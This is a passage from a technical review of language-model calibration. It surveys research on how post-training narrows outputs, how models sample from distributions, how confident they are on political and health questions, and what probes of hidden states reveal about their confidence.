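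Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can account for much of the change. In one series of models writing stories, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17. In OLMo 2, SFT had the larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter model (a 42% drop, against 21% for DPO), but DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model (a 26% drop, against 15% for SFT).

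#### Narrow output is not the same as overconfidence

A low branching factor doesn't show that a model is overconfident. Two equally likely synonyms give a branching factor of 2 even when the meaning is certain. Reasoning models had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models at every matched length on MMLU, but Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately.

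A high token probability can reflect a habit of wording rather than correctness. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on GSM8K maths problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 99.5%. Forcing the model to start with one of the next 19 most likely tokens instead barely changed its accuracy.

Concentration does have practical effects on questions with right answers. When Yang and colleagues loosened the sampling settings on science and maths questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base version of Llama 3 70B but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the chat version. The paper says that such changes usually reduce post-trained models' accuracy by less than 10%, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by about 20%, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

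### Requests for a random choice

Concentration is plainly a fault when the user asks for variety. If a thousand people ask a model to flip a fair coin, about half should get heads. No single reply is wrong, but researchers can compare the replies with the correct distribution. The usual measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

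If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always answers A, the distance is 0.3.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to sample from stated distributions, using 200 separate calls for each. Given a target of 70% A and 30% B, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

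Changing the temperature couldn't fix this. For some targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14, which at temperature 1 makes the first about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Reaching a 70/30 split would require a temperature of

$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}\approx 17$$

OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The same model did far better when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply than when asked to sample from it. Over five targets, the average distance from the target was 0.03 for descriptions and 0.52 for samples. Rewording the sampling request six ways or giving the model a step-by-step procedure barely helped, partly because the procedure needed a random number.

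The comparison somewhat favors descriptions, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model could repeat it. A test on 100 opinion survey questions avoided this problem. The distance from the real survey results averaged 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 different imagined respondents, and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions between calls reduced the error of the first method by about a fifth.

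Post-training makes sampling worse. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the chat model for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2 it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code but no instruction tuning had an average distance of 0.17. The base models didn't sample well either, and failed on the more complicated targets.

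#### Reading the probabilities directly

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the probability of every number a model could choose, because repeated calls can't separate the model's own probabilities from the effects of the sampling method. For numbers up to 30, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, so nearly all of the bias came from the model's own probabilities.

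Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, looked at token probabilities for ten chance scenarios, such as rolling a die, drawing a card or spinning a roulette wheel. They sampled five replies per prompt from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, using prompts with and without a word such as "fair" or "randomly". Every reply was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities were far from the outcomes' correct probabilities.

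| GPT-4.1's reply | Correct probability | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for fairness or randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 | 0.028 |

Both models chose heads and rolled a 4 every time. The added words usually helped GPT-4.1 a little, but made DeepSeek more certain in four scenarios. For example, the probability of its die roll rose from 0.3 to 0.59. Each average covers only five replies, and sampling favours likely replies, so the averages overstate the probability of a typical outcome. This bias is too small to explain the coin and dice results.

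A model that gives "4" a 96% probability when asked to roll a die isn't overconfident in the usual sense, because the request has no right answer. The 96% would be a calibration error only if someone took it as a forecast of a real die roll.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A request for a long factual answer combines both kinds of prompt, because the wording of the answer is open but many of its statements are true or false. Marking the whole answer right or wrong loses too much information. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

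Researchers instead split the answer into small claims, such as a person's birthplace and birth year. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) formalizes this by giving each claim a confidence from 0 to 1 and a label, 1 if outside evidence supports the claim and 0 if not. Researchers can then compute the usual measures, such as ECE and the Brier score, over claims instead of answers.

A claim's confidence may come from the probabilities of its tokens or from a number the model states. The labels often come from another language model. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 long answers in each of eight categories, including biographies, cities and films. The researchers rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own, and GPT-4o labelled it.

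Claims in the same answer aren't independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name may get every later detail wrong. So 200 claims from ten biographies are weaker evidence than 200 separate questions. Claim-level scores also don't count what an answer leaves out, so a model can look well calibrated by writing only what is obvious.

Calibration can change within a single answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used tasks whose answers divide into steps with known correct values, so it needed no grader. With average token probability as the confidence measure, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Corrections fitted separately for each confidence bin, using answers marked right or wrong, kept ECE much lower after the opening part of the answer.

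The narrowing Yang and colleagues measured could help explain this rise. If a model's earlier text makes each next token more predictable without making it more accurate, average token probability will increasingly overstate accuracy. No experiment has tested this link directly, and the ECE values alone don't show whether the late calibration errors reflect overconfidence.

Claim-level confidence also lets a model leave out a doubtful detail without refusing the whole request. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), refusing to answer sharply lowered scores on long factual questions. Training models to estimate the reliability of each possible claim and state only the reliable ones raised Llama 3.1 8B's average factuality score from 61.5 to 71.8 without giving it new information. Removing either the reliability estimates or the claim selection generally lowered scores, so the gain seems to depend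 on both.

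## Prompt experiments: political and other contested questions

Researchers can measure a model's calibration on political questions that have factual answers. For example, they can ask whether the AfD, a far-right German party, supports permanent border controls inside the EU, because the party has published its position. Whether the EU should have those controls is a matter of opinion, so researchers can measure only how certain the model is and how consistent its stance is.

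### Party positions and weak evidence

Voting advice websites can be used to check answers to factual questions about politics, because before an election parties tell the site whether they agree with each of a list of policy statements, and why. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used two such sites to write 485 questions about seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections. They asked Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question once, at temperature zero.

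Each prompt asked for a party's position on one statement and normally included a short passage that stated and explained it. The researchers then changed this evidence in five ways:

- Absent: they removed the passage.
- Vague: a language model rewrote the passage to hide the party's position. One rewritten passage called peace in Europe a top priority but no longer said whether the party supported arming Ukraine.
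- Contradictory: they added a second passage that gave the same party the opposite position.
- Noisy: they surrounded the passage with four irrelevant ones.
- Counterfactual: they replaced the party's position with that of an ideologically distant party.

Three smaller models judged the answers by majority vote on a list of yes-or-no questions. Four of these questions made up the calibration score: whether the answer committed to a definite position, hedged, pointed out the limits of the evidence, or drew on outside knowledge. When the evidence was clear, an answer had to commit and not hedge to pass. When the evidence was absent, vague or contradictory, it had to state the limits and not commit. Drawing on outside knowledge always counted as a failure. The judges also scored faithfulness to the passage and political impartiality.

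For the German parties, calibration was the lowest of the three scores at 85%, and impartiality was the highest at 98%. The average of all three was 97% with clear evidence, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. Because impartiality stayed near 100%, the other two scores must have averaged roughly 78% with vague evidence and 70% with contradictory evidence. Noisy and counterfactual evidence changed the overall average by no more than one percentage point.

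When the evidence was vague, only 61% of answers pointed out its limits, and 24% added claims that weren't in the passage. When the evidence was contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often committed to the first passage about a German party. That passage usually gave the party's real position, so the models may have been relying on prior knowledge rather than passage order. The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch test.

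When the models had no evidence, the researchers scored only calibration. GPT-5.4 declined every time and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%, because they usually said that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's did 79% of the time.

The prompt told the models to say so if they couldn't find the answer in the passage, so it was reasonable to mark these replies as failures. But if Claude had given them a confidence of 93%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them in the usual sense. The calibration score measures whether an answer's wording suits the evidence supplied, and doesn't use numerical confidence. The judges also knew what kind of evidence each prompt contained, and Peters and colleagues did not check the judges' verdicts against human ones.

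A model's caution also depended on the party. With no evidence, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the other parties. Peters and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to answer from memory when they have strong prior expectations about a party, but they inferred this from the results and did not measure those expectations.

### Questions with a false premise

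A model may know a party's position and still fail to correct a user who has it wrong. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this in German with 147 facts about the positions of four parties in the 2024 European election. They asked about each fact in three ways:

- Is it true that the AfD is in favour of permanent border controls? (The right answer is yes.)
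- Is it true that the AfD is not in favour of them? (The right answer is no.)
- Did voters resent the fact that the AfD is not in favour of them? (The right response is to reject the premise.)

The third kind is a loaded question, and the researchers wrote six for each fact. They sampled three answers to every question. Seven annotators classified the answers to the loaded questions, counting an admission of ignorance as a rejection.

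| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, right answer yes: accuracy | 89.5% | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Direct question, right answer no: accuracy | 63.6% | 50.2% | 43.1% |
| Loaded question: rejected the false premise | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Loaded question: accepted it | 41.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |
| Loaded question: unclear | 20.5% | 48.1% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o and Mistral were much more accurate when the right answer was yes, which can affect how well calibrated they appear. A model that always said yes would have a semantic confidence of 1 on every direct question. It would look perfectly calibrated if the researchers asked only about true statements, even though it would be wrong about every false one.

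Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failure to reject false premises. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three answers for only 53% of the loaded questions. When it got at most one of the six right, it accepted the premise in all three answers for 85% of the loaded questions. Its direct answers were about equally consistent in both cases, so their consistency wouldn't predict which false premises it would reject.

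Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this behaviour to people's reluctance to contradict each other. They also collected answers to loaded questions with true premises but did not analyse them, so it isn't known how often the models reject correct premises. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD unusually often, even when its direct answers suggested that it didn't know the party's position. It may be more willing to challenge any claim about that party, true or false, which the unanalysed answers could help to check.

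### The missing comparison with other facts

These results don't show whether models are worse calibrated on political facts than on other facts, because none of the sources here compares the two. Peters and colleagues judged wording, Lachenmaier and colleagues measured accuracy without recording confidence, and both used only political questions.

A fair comparison would use the same models, question format and measure of confidence for both sets of questions. The two sets should also be about equally hard, because models tend to look more overconfident on harder questions. They should have the same balance of yes and no answers, because the models tend to agree. The age of the facts matters too. The three models in the loaded-question experiment came out in April and May 2024, shortly before the election they were asked about, so some of the party positions may have been too recent for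 their training data.

### Certainty in parliamentary votes

On questions of opinion, the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers show how strongly it favours one of them. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They told the models to reply only "for" or "against", or "abstain" on the Spanish motions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

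If $P_+$ is the probability of "for" and $P_-$ the probability of "against", the certainty of a vote is

$$\frac{\max(P_+,P_-)}{P_++P_-}$$

It ranges from 0.5, when the two are equally likely, to 1. The values for the two GPT models were nearly always close to 1. Llama 3 8B's were moderate, and those for Llama 2 7B and most of the other small models were lower and more spread out. Chen and colleagues interpret the GPT models' high certainty as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitments.

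Like the rescaled probabilities of answer letters on multiple-choice tests, the ratio leaves out every other reply. Probabilities of 0.18 and 0.02 give a certainty of 0.9, even though the other replies have a total probability of 0.8. With the Spanish prompts, for example, a model could give "abstain" a probability of 0.8 and still appear 90% certain of its vote.

Checking for invalid replies doesn't fully solve this, because at temperature zero a model that gives "for" a probability of 0.18 still replies "for" if no other token is more likely. Most of the models gave almost no invalid replies, but Mistral-7B gave them on 14.9% of the Dutch motions. Reporting $P_++P_-$ alongside the ratio, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues recommended for other restricted formats, would reveal the problem. It wouldn't show whether the first token matches what the model would write at length.

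High certainty may also have little to do with politics. Post-trained models concentrate their probability on one or a few answers for many kinds of request. When asked to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave the number it chose a probability above 0.9. The voting experiment included no non-political votes for comparison.

Tests with reworded prompts give some support to the idea that certainty reflects a stable position. The GPT models rarely changed their votes when the researchers rephrased the request or swapped the order of the options. The smaller models changed theirs more often. But a model that votes "for" on almost everything would also look certain and stable. GPT-4o mini did change its votes when the prompt attributed the same motions to a right-wing party, supporting fewer of them in all three countries.

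### Controversial and uncontroversial topics

An earlier comparison suggested that models are less consistent on controversial topics. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to generate roughly 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics. For the United States, the controversial topics included euthanasia and the uncontroversial ones included national parks. They tested models including GPT-4o and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B.

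The researchers measured how much a model's probabilities for "supports" and "opposes" varied across rewordings of one question and across different questions on the same topic. The score is zero if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely from one side to the other.

Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Across questions on the same topic, Llama 3's consistency was more than twice as high when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o's was only about 17% higher. A tendency to answer yes may explain part of this difference. Yes meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions about the United States but in only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always answered yes would look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. This tendency can't explain the whole pattern, because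 the models were also more consistent across rewordings of a single question when it was uncontroversial.

Base models were generally more consistent than chat models, and their consistency varied less from topic to topic. On controversial topics in the United States, the average inconsistency across related questions was 0.12 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.19 for the chat version. The chat version's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and zero on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base version.

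However, this measure favours models that spread their probability more evenly. Its maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of a standard measure of divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. On that scale, a model that moves from 60% support to 40% support scores only 0.07, although its most likely answer has changed. A chat model that moves nearly all its probability from one side to the other scores close to 0.46. Base models may therefore score as more consistent partly because they are less certain.

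The same problem affects the comparison with people. Each human answer counted as 100% for one side, so every change of mind received the largest possible penalty. This scoring may have contributed to the human participants' average inconsistency of 0.29, which suggests that the models were at least as consistent as people.

### Multiple-choice answers and free replies

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on social media posts instead of survey questions. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five differently worded multiple-choice prompts with the options support, oppose, neutral and not sure. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to go with a quote of the post. Gemma 3 27B classified each reply and comment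 by the side it took.

The format often changed the answer. Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer to at least four of the five multiple-choice questions in 73% of 2,000 cases. Among those cases, the multiple-choice answer matched the written reply in 59.8% and the quote comment in 55.4%, and all three matched in 48.9%. The reply and the quote comment seem to have matched more often, in 75.8% of cases, though the paper labels this figure as a second comparison between multiple choice and quote comments.

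Some of the disagreement comes from the judging. When annotators checked the judge on 35 posts, it had judged 31 replies and 28 quote comments correctly. The researchers also examined 30 cases of disagreement, with three answers in each. Of the 90 answers, 22 expressed only a weak or qualified opinion, ten missed the post's main point, nine said there was too little context, and five refused to take a position, all in response to multiple-choice prompts.

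Instruction tuning made neutral answers more common in all three model families that Osman and colleagues compared. The table shows multiple-choice results before and after tuning. The last column excludes "neutral" and "not sure" answers.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across prompts, all answers | Agreement, support or oppose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
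| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Overall agreement rose for Llama but fell for Gemma and Qwen. Among answers that took a side, agreement rose for all three, though only slightly for Gemma. Many of the tuned models' disagreements therefore involved a neutral answer, but switches between support and opposition were still common. Tuning may have raised agreement among answers that took a side without making the models' opinions firmer. If a tuned model answers "neutral" to posts on which it used to switch sides, the remaining answers will agree more often even if nothing else has changed.

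Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Agreement rose with size in the DeepSeek models, from 22.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 46.5% at 14 billion, but Gemma's was highest at 4 billion and Qwen's at 7 billion.

### Why a refusal can look like knowledge

Neutral answers and refusals complicate any measure of confidence based on entropy. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, point out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions may say "I don't know" with very low entropy, just as it does when it gives a confident, correct answer.

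If training pairs many different questions with nearly the same refusal, the model learns to predict each word of that refusal. It can then assign each word a probability close to 1, even when it could not answer the question correctly.

The same can happen when a model chooses from a list of options. Suppose it gives "neutral" a probability of 0.96, "support" 0.03 and "oppose" 0.01. The entropy is 0.27 bits, and it would be the same if the probabilities of "neutral" and "support" were swapped, so it doesn't show whether the model has a firm opinion. Nor does the ratio used for the parliamentary votes, which would put the model's certainty in "support" at 0.75 even though "support" and "oppose" together have only 4% of the probability.

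Mason and Anand mention low-entropy refusals as a limitation of their method but do not measure how common they are. Their experiments used questions with unknowable answers, not political ones. Average token entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well in four models (AUROC 0.757), but it failed on citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. They attribute this to the familiar format of a citation, which a model can easily fill with plausible details. A stock refusal could have low entropy for a similar reason.

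### Stated and internal certainty on health claims

If high certainty reflected a firm opinion, it should help predict whether a model changes its answer when challenged. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) studied this with 12 health claims. Some were plainly false, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Others exaggerated a real effect or were too absolute, such as the claim that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings no further benefit.

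Models rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. For two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured internal certainty. This is the same concentration measure that Yax and colleagues used, applied to the seven possible ratings. If $C$ is stated confidence and $H$ is the entropy in bits, the gap between them is

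$$C-\Big(1-\frac{H}{\log_2 7}\Big)$$

The paper calls this a calibration gap, but it measures the difference between two kinds of confidence, not between confidence and accuracy. It can also make a model look overconfident when it isn't. A model that splits its probability evenly between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" has an internal certainty of 0.64. If it states a confidence of 0.95, the gap is 0.31, even though all of its probability is on answers that disagree.

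The researchers then showed each model a claim that contradicted its rating. They varied the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They measured persuasion as the distance the rating moved towards the new claim, divided by a score for the combined strength of source and evidence.

All four models tested, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, shifted little on the plainly false claims and usually shifted more on the exaggerated and absolute ones. The table shows how two measures of uncertainty correlated with the size of the shift, adjusted for strength in the same way.

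| Correlation with size of shift | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stated and internal certainty | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Change in entropy after the challenge | 0.12 | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak, with even the largest, 0.19, accounting for less than 4% of the variation. Qwen's 0.18 and Llama's 0.19 are statistically significant, but each model's 192 data points come from only 12 claims, so the evidence is weaker than 192 independent points would provide. Dividing each shift by the challenge's strength also affects the results, because a two-point shift counts 16 times as much after the weakest challenge as after the strongest. Qi and Lerman caution that their findings may not apply to political questions.

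### What a neutral answer might mean

A neutral answer to a political question could be appropriately modest, because the question may have no right answer or a short post may give too little context to judge. The neutrality could also be a style the model learned in training that hides a firm leaning.

The WorldPOLL results suggest that neutrality is at least partly a learned style. Neutral answers became more common after instruction tuning in all three model families, and few stayed neutral across all formats. But the free-writing prompts asked the model to express its own view, so a model that stopped being neutral may just have been following instructions.

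There is less evidence that neutral answers hide firm leanings. Before tuning, the base models rarely answered "neutral", but their answers agreed across prompts only 57% to 61% of the time. Many of the opinions that tuning replaced with neutral answers may therefore not have been firm. Some models have clear leanings but express them openly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42 of 100 posts from Russia's opposition and opposed 2. It supported 4 of 100 posts from the ruling party and opposed 17.

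A better test would take the posts to which a model answers "neutral", remove that option, and ask about each post in several wordings. If the model chose the same side every time, that would be evidence of a hidden leaning, but if its choices varied, "neutral" would be the more accurate answer. Chen and colleagues forced models to choose a side on the Dutch and Norwegian motions, but they didn't first check which motions the models would have been neutral about.

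## What hidden states reveal about confidence

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its hidden states as well as its output. Hidden states are the lists of numbers (activations) that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The output alone can't show whether a neutral answer hides a firm leaning, or whether a stated "95%" reflects anything the network computed in reaching its answer.

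Studies of hidden states can support three separate claims about a confidence signal:

- Decoding: a classifier can read the signal from the activations.
- Causation: changing the signal changes what the model does.
- Calibration: as a number from 0 to 1, the signal matches the share of answers that are right.

Evidence that a model's hidden states contain information that predicts its errors is not evidence that the model uses that information to judge its own answers. For example, a classifier could easily decode which language a question is in. If the model is often wrong in Yoruba, the language would help predict its errors, even if the model did not use it to judge its answers.

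### How a probe is built

A probe that predicts whether answers are right takes four steps to build:

1. Give the model many questions and save its activations at one layer and one position, usually the last token of the prompt.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from the activations, without changing the model itself.
4. Test the classifier on new questions, then on other subjects and other types of prompt.

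The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations, training finds a weight for each of them (together written $w$) and a constant $b$, and the probe's confidence is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training minimises log loss, which makes the model's average confidence on the training questions equal its accuracy on them. Good calibration on similar questions is therefore unsurprising, and the tests on other subjects are more informative.

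The idea goes back to P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. P(IK) predicts from the question alone how often the model's answers at temperature 1 will be right. If seven of ten sampled answers are right, the training target is 0.7. They added a classification layer and fine-tuned the model with it, whereas most later probes leave the model unchanged.

The model was trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, only on bare questions, but its predictions also responded to other information in the prompt. For one question, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a source article was added. It also rose with good hints for maths problems and responded sensibly to misleading ones.

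P(IK) seems to contain some information about the particular model, not only about how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's. On unfamiliar subjects, though, P(IK) was poorly calibrated.

### Probes before and after the answer

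Writing an answer should give a model more evidence about whether it can solve a problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested this with five open chat models on nine question sets. Each model stated its chance of success, answered the question, and then stated the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of each confidence request.

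Probes that read the activations after the answer did better than probes that read them before the answer. The table shows average AUROC and includes a third kind of probe, which Kale calls distilled.

| Questions | Before the answer | Before the answer, distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

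The distilled probe also uses only the activations from before the answer, but it is trained to predict the after-answer probe's confidence instead of whether the answer is correct. By these averages, it closes between half and three quarters of the gap. Waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as using the distilled probe.

Kale reports that distillation beats ordinary training with as few as 25 examples. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the after-answer probe had already learned from the full set of marked answers.

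On factual and logic questions, the best probes had an ECE 0.17 to 0.20 lower than stated confidence. On maths the difference was only 0.01 before the answer and 0.06 after it. This comparison favours the probes, because they were fitted to marked answers while stated confidence was not corrected. The probes' AUROC was also 0.05 to 0.15 higher. This is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from stated confidence, because rescaling stated confidence would not have changed its AUROC.

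The probes were best calibrated in the middle of the network, around layers 16 to 24, and often got worse in the last layers. The distilled probes carried over to other question sets in the same domain but did much worse when Kale moved them from factual questions to maths.

### How far probes agree with stated confidence

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found almost no agreement between how probes and the confidence numbers models state rank questions, with a rank correlation of 0.086. The rankings should be similar if both measured the same underlying confidence. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on six sets of factual and maths questions, and set their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

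Their probes were unusual in predicting whether ten sampled answers would have higher semantic entropy than was typical for that model and question set, rather than whether an answer would be right. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

Models' stated confidence was also inconsistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The pairwise correlations between the three formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. Nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever confidence exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90.

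#### Calibration without much information

Ghosh and colleagues then corrected each signal using marked answers and compared the results on 842 questions. They split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 answers, with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 in the two groups, reliability is 0.024, resolution is 0.0024 and uncertainty is 0.2244. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is 0.246.

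| Signal, after correction | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Once corrected, stated confidence was as well calibrated as the probe, mostly because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%. Agreement among answers had twice the ECE but also twice the resolution. The large ECE advantage of Kale's probes over uncorrected stated confidence may therefore come more from the correction than from the activations, though the probe here did have higher resolution than stated confidence.

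#### A check against the words of the question

A probe may detect only which words a question contains. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier on word counts alone, giving more weight to rare words.

On factual questions, the probes usually worked by 5% of the way through the network. But at the layer where a probe first worked, the word-count classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases. For example, on questions about popular subjects, a probe of Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.864 at that layer, compared with 0.882 for the word-count classifier. The early signal may come from the phrasing of the question, without any retrieval of facts.

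In every case that passed the study's checks, a probe on some later layer beat the word counts, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the probe's AUROC reached 0.941. On GSM8K's maths problems, word counts were of little use, and the probes began to work only 30% to 60% of the way through the network. Kale's comparison had no word-count baseline, so it isn't clear how much of its probes' success came from the wording of the questions.

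Ghosh and colleagues also planned to compare a base model with its post-trained version, but had to drop this because the base model used only two of the five confidence phrases, "certain" and "no idea".

### What post-training leaves in place

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and post-trained models without relying on stated confidence. The researchers gave both kinds of model simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Subtracting the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones gives a direction in the activations that separates the two.

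The direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones barely changed in post-training. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified the chat version's activations as true or false with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a probe built from the chat version itself. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction in the chat model could also flip its verdict on a statement between true and false.

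Other directions did change between the base model and the chat model. When Du and colleagues removed the chat model's own refusal direction, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model lowered that share only to 95%.

These results make it less likely that post-trained models become overconfident because they lose the distinction between true and false. But the statements were easy, and the researchers supplied them. A model could keep this distinction in statements about well-known cities and still be badly calibrated on its own answers to difficult questions.

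### Entropy neurons

Post-training might instead change a mechanism that controls how widely the model spreads its probability. In some models, a few units in the last layer, called entropy neurons, do this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

To compute token scores, the network first divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on any token's score. GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 dimensions, has about a dozen such directions.

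An entropy neuron writes almost entirely along these directions. It doesn't favour any token, but it makes the hidden state larger, so the normalisation step shrinks everything else. If $x$ is the part of the hidden state that affects the scores, $W$ the matrix and $s$ the size of the whole hidden state, the scores are roughly

$$z=\frac{Wx}{s}$$

Doubling $s$ halves every score, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2.

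Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons work through the normalisation. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the test while holding the normalisation constant. Holding it constant substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, as expected if they work through it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. When the model was continuing repeated text, the entropy neurons raised its entropy, which limits the loss when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong.

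Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain how post-training changes confidence, even though these neurons can change confidence without changing the answer. They listed the ten clearest entropy neurons in the base and post-trained versions of three models. Each pair shared eight to ten of these neurons, and a measure combining the neurons' weight size with their direct effect on the scores differed by less than 2%.

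The evidence shows only that post-training doesn't create new entropy neurons or much alter what the existing ones write. Their effect also depends on how strongly earlier layers activate them, and Du and colleagues compared weights, not activations. Ruling out entropy neurons would require measuring their activations on the same questions before and after post-training.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

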